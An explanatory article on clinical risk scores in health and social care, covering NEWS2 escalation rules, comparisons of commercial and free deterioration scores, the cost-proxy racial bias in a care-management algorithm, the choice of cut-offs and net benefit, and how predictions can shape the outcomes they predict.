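# Risk scores in health and social care: who decides on escalation, monitoring and priority

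## What is a care risk score, and how does it lead to action?

A care risk score is a number or category, produced by software or a paper checklist, that estimates how much care a person needs or how likely some future event is. Hospitals use these scores to find patients who are getting worse. Emergency departments use them to order the queue, and insurers and public agencies use them to decide how much help someone will get at home. A score has an effect only through the response an organisation has tied to it, such as a call to a doctor, an extra overnight check or a weekly allowance of paid care.

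The best-known care risk scores are early warning scores, which estimate the chance that a hospital patient will worsen seriously in the next hours or days. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, date their use to the 1990s. They are based on the idea that breathing, pulse or blood pressure often becomes abnormal before a patient collapses. Some patients show no such warning, and estimates of how often it occurs differ considerably. Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken (2025), in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, cite 59% of deteriorations, while Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021), in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, cite 84% of patients who go on to a serious event such as cardiac arrest.

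British hospitals at first used many early warning scores, each with its own measurements and points, so a nurse who changed hospital could face an unfamiliar chart. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), a professional body, considers that variety potentially dangerous. To replace these scores, it published a single National Early Warning Score in 2012 and the current version, NEWS2, in 2017. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, now requires NEWS2 in acute hospitals and ambulance services.

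### From measurements to a changed plan of care

A risk score leads to a change in care in six steps. Someone enters data, a chart or computer turns the data into a score, the score crosses a cut-off (the value that triggers an action), a message goes out, a person responds, and the patient's care changes.

NEWS2 uses measurements that ward staff already take: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood is carrying), systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, which includes new confusion. According to the Royal College of Physicians' web guide, *The National Early Warning Score*, each measurement is given up to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The highest possible total is 20.

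Take an invented patient, a woman on a general ward with a chest infection, at two sets of checks four hours apart.

| Measurement | 2 pm | Points | 6 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 118 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
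| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.8 | 0 | 37.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **7** |

None of the evening readings is extreme, which shows why it helps to add the points up. The Royal College of Physicians points out that a patient can reach a total of 12, with a very high risk of a bad outcome, without any reading in the most severe band. Two of this patient's three new points come from a treatment, because a member of staff put her on oxygen. The score records only whether she is on oxygen, so it will add no more points for oxygen if she later needs far more of it. For patients with COVID-19, the college therefore told staff to call a clinician competent to make the decision whenever oxygen needs increased, whatever the total.

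Staff make judgements that affect the score before they add it up. Some patients with chronic lung disease have a target oxygen saturation of 88–92%, and a clinician can choose a second oxygen scale for them. A reading of 90% on ordinary air scores 3 on the standard scale and 0 on the second. The score also depends on accurate measurement. If the nurse had guessed the evening breathing rate at 20 instead of counting 23, the total would have been 5, and a less specialised team would have come. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite ethnographic research in which 42% of nursing staff's actions in spotting and reporting deterioration departed from the NEWS protocol. These departures included inaccurate breathing rates, late record-keeping and selective calls for help.

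The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lists the actions that follow from the total score. The table below condenses it and adds the risk bands from the College's *Chart 2* (2017).

| NEWS2 total | Risk band | Minimum checks | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Ward staff continue routine checks |
| 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse must assess the patient, and decides whether to check more often or escalate |
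| 3 in any one measurement | Low–medium | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews and decides on escalation |
| 5–6 | Medium | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests urgent assessment by staff competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | High | Continuous | The nurse informs the medical team at once, at specialist registrar level or above; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

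At 2 pm, one registered nurse makes the decision, and the next check can be as late as 8 pm. At 6 pm, the same nurse must contact a specialist registrar, a doctor well into specialist training, and a team that includes someone with advanced airway skills, and monitoring becomes continuous. The doctors must also consider moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit, which would change her care more than anything else in the table. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues give typical staffing as one nurse for six to ten patients in basic ward care, one for two in high dependency and one for each patient in intensive care.

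These calls are frequent. The Royal College of Physicians reports an estimate that in a typical large British hospital about 20% of sets of observations reach a score of 5 and about 10% reach 7. Many of these patients will not need urgent treatment, and some patients who do need it will score low. Physician's Weekly's *Examining NEWS2 as a Predictor of Time-Critical Treatment Requirements* summarises a study by Goodacre and colleagues that measured both errors in 3,990 adults at one English emergency department. Of the patients who needed time-critical treatment, 51.8% had a first score above 4 (the score's sensitivity at that cut-off). Of all the patients who scored above 4, 25.8% needed such treatment (its positive predictive value). People with open fractures or in need of emergency surgery often had low scores, as one might expect from a score based only on vital signs.

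With a paper chart, the nurse passes on the message. Software can also calculate the score and send the alert itself, which the college accepts provided the points and cut-offs stay as published. Scott and colleagues describe an American emergency department where a score of 5 triggered a text to the pagers of the charge nurse and the physician, with only the score and bed number. A hospital in Taiwan also displayed warnings on screen savers and an electric board.

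The Royal College of Physicians lets each hospital agree who responds, how quickly and with what skills, provided that the arrangements hold around the clock. Once the responder has seen the patient, its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* recommends recording the time of the call, the time and grade of the response, the treatment plan and a trigger score for calling again, set for that patient.

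The evidence that these scores and the responses they trigger save lives is weaker than their wide use suggests. Scott and colleagues pooled eleven studies and found lower odds of death in hospital where staff used NEWS or NEWS2 (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), but they rated the certainty of that result as low. Seventeen of the twenty studies in their review compared a hospital with its own past and had no control group. Seven introduced the score alongside other changes, such as training or a new response team, which could also explain a fall in deaths. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* concludes that earlier reviews and randomised trials show no clear benefit. It argues that a score can help only if it adds to what staff can already see and they are able to act on it.

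### Rules-based and machine-learning scores

NEWS2 is a rules-based score. A group of people set the points in advance, using hospital data, existing scores and their own clinical opinion, and anyone can check the result by hand. In a machine-learning score, software uses past records to work out how much weight to give each piece of information. Commercial products such as the Epic Deterioration Index, which runs inside the records system of many American hospitals, get their weights this way.

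*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model fitted to 32,787 admissions at a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England. The model uses blood tests and recent trends as well as vital signs. Among later patients, 60% of its red alerts were correct, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. The comparison is retrospective and covers only one hospital. Part of the gap may also reflect a stricter cut-off, since the team found that a model score of 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 of 7 and then set the red alert at 80. However, they report that the model caught a comparable share of deteriorations.

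The two kinds of score are often linked. The Wigan model takes the NEWS2 total as one of its inputs. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian model that predicts, two to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger a red flag under Between the Flags, the rules-based alert system the team's Queensland hospital already required. The team chose this target (the outcome a score predicts) because hospital records include many patients whom staff treated in response to an alert, and a model trained on deaths would tend to underestimate the danger those patients had been in.

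A care risk score raises much the same questions of authority whichever method produces it. A nurse with a NEWS2 of 7 and a nurse with a red alert from a model both need to know whom they must call and whether they are allowed not to. The method does affect how easily a nurse can argue with the score. She can see which readings produced a 7, but a model needs a further layer of software to show what drove its estimate, such as the one Brankovic and colleagues built.

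### Four levels of authority

Some scores only provide information on a screen. In one American hospital in the review by Scott and colleagues, software continuously displayed the score to every member of the care team, next to vital signs and laboratory results. NEWS2 has a similar role outside hospital. The Royal College of Physicians has set no thresholds for action in community settings, where the total only informs a clinician's judgement.

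An output can also be advice. When a patient's score reached 7, another American hospital sent the patient's nurse a "best practice advisory" recommending attention, and the nurse weighed that recommendation.

A score has more force when staff must respond to it. Once a hospital has adopted the NEWS2 table, the score sets a minimum response, which staff can exceed freely but can go below only with someone else's agreement. Under the rules of the Royal College of Physicians, a professional who is worried about a patient with a low score should escalate anyway. One who thinks a high score exaggerates the danger has to take that view to a more senior decision-maker, and the reasons for not acting should go in the notes.

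Staff may also depart from a required response in practice. For *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units*, Ohlsen, Hartveit and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff in nine units. National guidance recommends NEWS2 and discourages changes to its cut-offs, but all nine units had come to accept some high scores without escalating, for example when a patient's readings had been abnormal for a long time. Two had raised the general cut-off for calling a doctor, and three checked patients with raised scores less often than the protocol sets out. The units themselves had decided on most of these changes. The researchers considered some of them sound clinical reasoning, but not the practice of accepting a high score merely because it had persisted. The written rule is therefore weak evidence of how far a score determines what staff do on a given ward.

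A binding result is at the far end. It takes effect, and the staff who produced it cannot change it. Under the algorithm that Australia introduced to set older people's home care funding, which a later section discusses, assessors entered the answers but could not change the resulting level of funding. No early warning score works like this, because a member of staff still has to go to the patient.

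### Who has power over the outcome

The vendor, the company that builds or sells the software, usually decides what a score predicts and which data go in. NEWS2 is unusual in having no such vendor, since the college lets anyone use it for free provided they do not modify it. In Wigan, the hospital used a model that its own staff had built.

The care organisation (the hospital, home care provider, insurer or agency that puts a score to use) chooses the responders and pays for them. This may be the greatest power in the NEWS2 system, because calling for a critical care team at night achieves little if none is on duty. Front-line staff control both the measurements and the response. They also use the score to influence each other. Nurses told Langkjaer and colleagues that a high score helped them argue for a doctor to come, and that their worry was sometimes taken less seriously when the score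 was low.

Payers (insurers and the public bodies that fund care) can make a score compulsory, as NHS England did with NEWS2. They have the most at stake when the result is binding, because it then determines what they will spend.

In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects providers of health and social care, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that counts as a medical device. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated in May 2026, states that the CQC does not assess or approve particular technologies. The CQC expects providers to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them, which would be hard to reconcile with a binding risk score. It also lists unclear accountability when something goes wrong as a risk.

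Patients and their families have had the least formal power, though this is changing in children's care. NHS England is extending its early warning system for children to emergency departments, and LBC's *NHS A&Es roll out 'early warning system'* reports that a concern from a parent, a carer or the child can trigger immediate escalation even when the score is low. The 2017 guidance for adults gives the power to override a low score to the attending healthcare professional.

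## Who chooses the score, what it predicts and where the cut-off falls?

Before a nurse sees a patient's score, other people have decided which score the hospital uses, which outcome it predicts and how high it must be before anyone has to act. Many of them never work on the ward. Their decisions can change which patients get attention even if every nurse follows the protocol exactly.

### Buying a score

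In the United States, a hospital's choice of score often follows from its choice of electronic record system, a much larger purchase. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Some of these models deal with billing or appointments, but the most common use was to predict how an inpatient's health would develop. Among hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% used such models, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record system, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built their own.

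Hospitals in a larger group were also far more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive models (86% against 37%). The group's head office probably makes some of the decisions. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the recent growth in home-built models and models from other companies to whole groups adopting them at once.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) put the share of hospitals using predictive models in 2025 at 69% in their table and 66% in their text. Neither figure shows a decline from Chang and colleagues' figure, because Richwine and colleagues counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while Chang and colleagues left them out. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with records systems from Epic, the market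 leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive models than hospitals with other systems.

Convenience explains some of this, since a score from the record vendor can draw on data already in the system, but that is no evidence that the score is any good. In one of the few direct comparisons, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) measured how well six early warning scores predicted deterioration across 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System from March 2019 to November 2023. They defined deterioration as a death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which happened in 4.6% of stays.

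Three of the scores are free for hospitals to use: NEWS2, the original NEWS, and the older Modified Early Warning Score. The three commercial scores are the Epic Deterioration Index, the Rothman Index and eCART, a machine-learning score that Edelson and Churpek helped to develop. Each score has its own scale, so the researchers matched the cut-offs to those of NEWS. The lower cut-off for each score has the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5. The higher cut-off has the specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the score does not flag) closest to that of a NEWS of 7.

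| Score | AUROC | Stays flagged, lower cut-off | Deteriorations caught, lower cut-off | Stays flagged, higher cut-off | Deteriorations caught, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 12.9% | 76.1% |
| NEWS2 (free) | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 13.9% | 65.4% |
| NEWS (free) | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 14.2% | 67.3% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 8.0% | 47.5% |
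| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 10.5% | 53.7% |
| Modified Early Warning Score (free) | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 16.7% | 64.9% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

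At the lower cut-off, Epic's index flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorations, so a hospital using it would have had more work and less benefit. At the higher cut-off, it flagged fewer stays and also caught fewer deteriorations, so the two are harder to rank from the counts alone. eCART, which also uses machine learning, caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS at the lower cut-off while flagging 41,540 fewer stays. A buyer therefore learns little from the fact that a score uses AI.

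Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from patents on eCART, and Edelson also has equity in AgileMD, a software company, which is a reason for an independent check of eCART's lead. The good result for NEWS is harder to attribute to self-interest, since nobody earns royalties from it, although a poor result for Epic could help a competitor. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Edelson and colleagues cite studies at three other American universities where Epic's index performed worse than it did at Yale, though it still appeared to beat NEWS in two of them. Those studies defined deterioration differently.

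In the Yale study, the median warning time at the higher cut-off was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for Epic's index and 0 for the Rothman Index. These medians depend partly on how many deteriorations each score missed, because the researchers counted each miss as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations at that cut-off, so its median would have been zero however early its correct alerts came.

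Hospitals usually buy a score without seeing a table like this one. According to Edelson and colleagues, nobody had published full results at every cut-off for Epic's index or the Rothman Index before their study, and Epic's own development work had not been peer reviewed. They add that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms. They suggest NEWS as the standard comparator for any new score. This is practical for a buyer, because a hospital can calculate NEWS from its own past records at no charge and see whether a commercial product does better on the same patients.

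### Testing a score locally, and switching it off

A score that performs well at one hospital may perform less well at another, even within the same organisation. Across the seven Yale hospitals, the AUROC of Epic's index ranged from 0.727 to 0.856. It was lowest at the hospital with the oldest patients. NEWS also had its lowest AUROC there, but still reached 0.784.

Many hospitals test their predictive models, though often only some of them. The best-known figures come from a study by Nong and colleagues (2025), which used the 2023 round of the same national survey. According to the University of Minnesota, the study found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures appear to refer to hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues report almost the same shares for that group in 2023 (63% and 44%), but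 the shares rise to 80% and 73% when they include hospitals that tested only a few models.

By 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive models tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% tested all or most for bias. Including hospitals that tested only some of their models, the figures were 82% and 74%. After installation, 58% monitored all or most of their models, and 79% monitored at least some. The survey is limited evidence of good practice because about half of the hospitals responded, usually through the chief information officer, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a quick check. Respondents at another 15% of hospitals with models did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias.

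Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports that hospitals were more likely to test models for inpatient risk than those for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suspect that managers wrongly see administrative models as low-risk. A score that picks patients for follow-up determines who gets care, even though it may look administrative.

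Hospitals often spread responsibility for this testing across several groups. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals named a special committee for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one of the listed groups, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, which have several lines of defence against faulty models. Sharing responsibility could also leave each group assuming that another has checked. The groups in the results do not include ward nurses or patients.

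There is much less evidence on who has the power to change a score than on its evaluation. The formula of a proprietary score normally belongs to its vendor. A hospital can retune a model it built itself, but the Royal College of Physicians' terms do not allow it to use NEWS2 with altered points. The cut-off and the alert are more often under local control. Edelson and colleagues mention an alert threshold of 65 for Epic's index at Stanford University, far above the 41 and 54 that matched NEWS at Yale. A cut-off of 65 would have caught only 30% of the Yale deteriorations. Response team nurses received alerts on their phones at four of the Yale group's seven hospitals. The Norwegian wards that Ohlsen and colleagues studied had changed some cut-offs themselves, against national advice.

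A hospital that pays for a score should in principle be able to turn it off. After a poor result for Epic's sepsis model in 2021, Singh, one of the researchers who had tested it, called for more regulatory oversight of such tools and more open-source models that hospitals can easily check and turn off if they prove useless (Medical Xpress, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 2021). Chang and colleagues report who evaluates models but not who may turn one off, so it is unclear how many of the committees in their survey could act on a bad result.

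### What the score predicts

The developer of a score has to choose a target that past records contain. Databases do not record need for care, so developers use a substitute such as deaths, admissions or bills. If the substitute differs systematically from need, the score will favour some patients over others even when it predicts the substitute accurately.

The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

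A large academic hospital gave the team access that outside researchers seldom get, to the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used two cut-offs. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to a primary care doctor, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

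At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 chronic conditions among Black patients and 3.8 among White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the automatic cut-off. If the score had measured need equally well in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would have been about equally ill on average.

The cause was the score's target, which was how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. The assumption that sicker people cost more was true up to a point, but the health system spent less on Black patients with the same level of illness. On average, Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They also had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. In a commentary reprinted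 beside the study in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus point out that treatment people cannot get is cheap by definition. A model trained on bills therefore rates people with poor access to care as healthier than they are.

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the disparity, not what any particular replacement score would achieve. The researchers also found that changing the score's target from cost to a measure of health brought more Black patients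 into the group.

The problem could arise without anyone at the hospital intending it. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen it, because it only appears when someone compares many patients with the same score. The vendor, which chose the target, and the health system, which held the medical records, were best placed to find it.

Some health systems have since built scores that predict other outcomes. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at the University of California, Davis, that also helps to find patients for care management. It predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months, and the team compared its predictions with actual outcomes by race and ethnicity, sex, and how well-off the area was. This check can find groups whose admissions the model underestimates, but it can't show whether admissions are a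 fair measure of need, because it uses them as the standard. Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost, too, seemed a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy. A hospital that reports testing its models for bias may have done only this kind of check.

The choice of target can also lead a vendor and a hospital to judge the same product differently. Epic built an early model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, note that Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 in their own patients. Singh, who took part in the Michigan test, said in a university press release republished by Medical Xpress that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic used billing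 codes, which Singh believes miss what matters to a health system or to patients.

Clinicians sometimes have a say in how a score is presented to patients. In *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives*, Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby followed a risk calculator for people with advanced heart failure who were considering an implanted heart pump. An early version gave the chance that the patient would die within a year, with or without the pump. Physicians asked the developers to show the chance of survival instead, and to put the figure without the pump first so that patients could see the improvement. Some wanted red, yellow and green bands for risk, while others feared that red would push patients towards a particular choice. Such changes can affect what a patient decides even though the calculation stays the same.

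### Where the cut-off falls

A lower cut-off catches more of the patients who need help and sends staff to more who do not. Net benefit is a standard way to put both on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who do not, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile.

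The fraction p/(1 − p) converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. Suppose that responding to a patient with sepsis does an amount of good B, and that responding to one without it does an amount of harm C, through lost staff time and needless treatment. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Acting breaks even when these are equal, so C/B = p/(1 − p). A doctor who would act at a risk of 10% therefore accepts up to nine false alarms for each case found, while one who would wait for a risk of 20% accepts up to four.

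The Michigan test of Epic's early sepsis model provides real numbers for the formula. It covered 38,455 hospital admissions, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions and found 843 of the sepsis cases. The other 6,128 alerts were false, about seven for every case found. The model missed the remaining two-thirds of sepsis cases, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. The table below shows the net benefit per 1,000 admissions and compares it with treating every patient as if flagged.

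| Risk at which acting is worthwhile (p) | False alarms accepted per case found | Net benefit of following the alert | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +13.5 | +17.2 |
| 10% | 9 | +4.2 | −37.4 |
| 12.1% | 7.3 | 0 | −62.1 |
| 20% | 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 |

If staff would want to act on a sepsis risk of 10% or more (p = 10%), the alert has a net benefit equivalent to finding 4.2 cases per 1,000 admissions without any false alarms. At p = 20% it does more harm than good, because the false alarms outweigh the cases found. The break-even point is 12.1%, the alert's positive predictive value (843 divided by 6,971). The break-even point equals the positive predictive value for any alert, because responding is worthwhile on average only if flagged patients are at greater risk than the level at which staff would want to act.

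Among patients the alert did not flag, 5.4% had sepsis. If staff think a check is worthwhile at an even lower risk, they should check everyone and ignore the alert. The early model was therefore useful only to a hospital whose p, the lowest risk at which a check is considered worthwhile, lay between about 5% and 12%. The choice of p is a judgement about the harm of a missed case and the burden of a wasted response, and it cannot be derived from accuracy figures.

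These results are for a version that Epic has since replaced. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 inpatient stays in four American health systems and reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. This is much higher than the earlier version's 0.63, although differences in patients and methods may explain part of the improvement. The researchers still found a low positive predictive value, many alerts and wide variation between institutions. They advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan for false positives and silence some alerts.

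Version 2's measured performance also depends on which predictions the evaluator counts, because the model updates its prediction many times during a stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, evaluated it in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. When they took only each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they counted every prediction, these fell to 0.62 and 4%. A nurse has to deal with alerts as they arrive, without knowing which prediction will be the highest. If each alert requires a fresh response, the 4% figure is closer to the nurse's experience, and the alert is useful only if a response is worthwhile at a risk below 4%. If staff respond once and then silence the alert for that patient, 14.5% may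 be the better guide, so the decision to silence repeat alerts can matter as much as the choice of model.

Some researchers propose fixed standards. Edelson and colleagues cite a suggestion by Byrd and colleagues that a high-risk cut-off should have a positive predictive value of at least 10%. Adopting this standard means accepting up to nine false alarms for each correct one, which may be more than a hospital with too few nurses can respond to.

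### When staffing sets the cut-off

The Yale figures give an estimate of how much work a cut-off creates. A NEWS of 5 flagged 115,301 stays in about 1,700 days, or 68 patients a day across the seven hospitals. A NEWS of 7 flagged 51,491, or 30 a day. These numbers count each patient once, so repeat alerts would add to them. If the hospitals' response teams could see only 30 new patients a day, they would have to wait for a score of 7, even if doctors thought patients with a score of 5 should be seen.

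A cut-off of 7 missed 2,817 deteriorations that a cut-off of 5 caught, between one and two a day. To catch them, staff would have had to respond to 63,810 more patients, about 23 for each extra deterioration. A hospital that moves from 5 to 7 because it lacks staff is in effect deciding that a 4% risk of death or intensive care does not justify a response. Doctors might choose a different figure if asked directly, but the hospital may set the cut-off to fit its staffing budget without asking them.

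Staffing is a legitimate part of the calculation. Edelson and colleagues warn that false alarms can take nurses and critical care beds away from patients who need them more, and each wasted visit does more harm on a short-staffed ward. This raises C in the formula, and therefore p. Problems arise when a hospital sets the cut-off to fit its staffing and then treats it as a measure of which patients are in danger. Patients just below the cut-off may be no safer than before, but the absence of an alert may reassure their nurse.

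A percentile cut-off fixes the number of places even more directly. The care management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, which always selects the top 3%, however ill the patients are overall. The researchers describe these programmes as expensive and the nurses and appointments as scarce, so limited capacity is probably the reason for the cut-off, though they do not explain why the hospital chose the 97th percentile.

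A better score can relieve some of this pressure. At the higher Yale cut-off, eCART flagged 4,809 fewer stays than NEWS and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. A hospital could reasonably compare the price of such a score with the cost of employing enough nurses to respond at a lower NEWS cut-off. But in many hospitals, the people who buy software and those who plan staffing may never make that comparison together.

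### High risk and the benefit of acting

The patients at greatest risk are not always the ones a response can help most. In an invented example, a man with advanced cancer has a 60% chance of dying this week, which a critical care team could reduce to 59%. A woman with a chest infection has a 15% chance, which prompt treatment could reduce to 5%. A score that predicts death ranks the man first, but the team would be ten times as likely to prevent a death by treating the woman.

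Obermeyer and colleagues explain that finding the people who will benefit most from extra help is a causal problem, because it requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without that help. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need, which is easier. This assumption may often be reasonable for care management, since someone with five chronic illnesses has more for a nurse to coordinate than someone with one. It is less safe where the help on offer cannot benefit some high-risk patients, or where staff are already doing everything they can.

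The net benefit formula has the same weakness if it gives every true positive full credit. In the Michigan test, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but staff had treated most of them promptly anyway. Only 183 of those flagged had not received antibiotics in good time. If the alert gets credit only for these 183, staff must respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one whose treatment was late, and the break-even point drops from 12.1% to 2.6%. This count is harsh, since an alert could also speed up treatment that was already timely, but it is closer to what a hospital wants to know.

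A model's score can depend on the suspicions of the staff it is supposed to warn. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order enters the record and can raise the patient's score. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's early model predicted sepsis better once doctors already suspected it. The AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers removed predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

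The updated version did much better on a similar test. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It seems to pick up signs of sepsis before staff act on them, though a doctor may have been worried for some time before ordering anything. Edelson and colleagues say it is unknown whether the six scores at Yale identify patients whose decline staff had not already noticed.

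### Predictions that change what happens

Once staff act on a score, their actions affect the outcome it was meant to predict, which can make a harmful score look accurate. Suppose a hospital has too few intensive care beds, and its records show that 80 out of 100 patients with a certain combination of illnesses died, many without ever getting a bed. A model trained on those records gives the next such patients an 80% risk of death, so doctors keep the beds for people with better chances. Again, 80 out of 100 die. An audit would show that the prediction was exactly right, even if half of the patients would have lived with intensive care.

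No accuracy check could find the error, because it would rely on deaths that the decision helped to cause. Retraining the model on the new records would only reproduce the old pattern. A hospital could pass every local test in the national survey and still have this error. The danger is greatest where a high score leads staff to withhold care, as it might when beds are scarce or a doctor believes treatment is futile.

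When a score leads to more care, it can make a correct prediction look wrong. A nurse responds to an alert and gets the patient treated, and the patient recovers without going to intensive care. The alert then counts as a false alarm in the hospital's figures. If the vendor retrains the model on such cases, the model may rate similar patients as low risk. Brankovic and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting red-flag alerts.

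A score is also harder to evaluate when the outcome it predicts depends on a staff decision. The Yale study counted transfer to intensive care as deterioration, but doctors arrange those transfers. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, so a high score may have prompted some of the transfers that then counted as correct predictions, or prompted treatment that prevented others. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that displaying the scores could have affected the outcomes, but are partly reassured by similar results at the hospitals with and without phone alerts. They raise the same doubt about an earlier study that counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, since staff may have made some of those calls because of Epic's score.

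Yang and colleagues treat this as a problem of cause and effect that a more accurate model would not solve. To find out whether acting on a score helps, researchers have to compare outcomes for similar patients when staff receive the alert and when they do not, as the trials of hospital alerts set out to do.

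## When a score warns that a hospital patient is getting worse, who should be told?

A hospital that adopts an early warning score has to decide who gets the warning and what that person must do. The patient's nurse knows the patient best, but usually can't order treatment and may already be worried about the patient. A rapid response team (staff with critical care skills who come to ward patients) can treat the patient at once, but it covers the whole hospital and hasn't met most of the patients it is called to. If everyone gets the warning, each person may assume that someone else will go.

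Early trials gave little reason to think automated alerts saved lives. Alerts about ward patients did not lower mortality in two American trials, by Bailey and colleagues (2013) and Kollef and colleagues (2014). Kollef's team sent its alerts directly to a rapid response team, so telling people with the skills to act was not enough to lower mortality. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, cite a systematic review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients, a description that fits Kollef's. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

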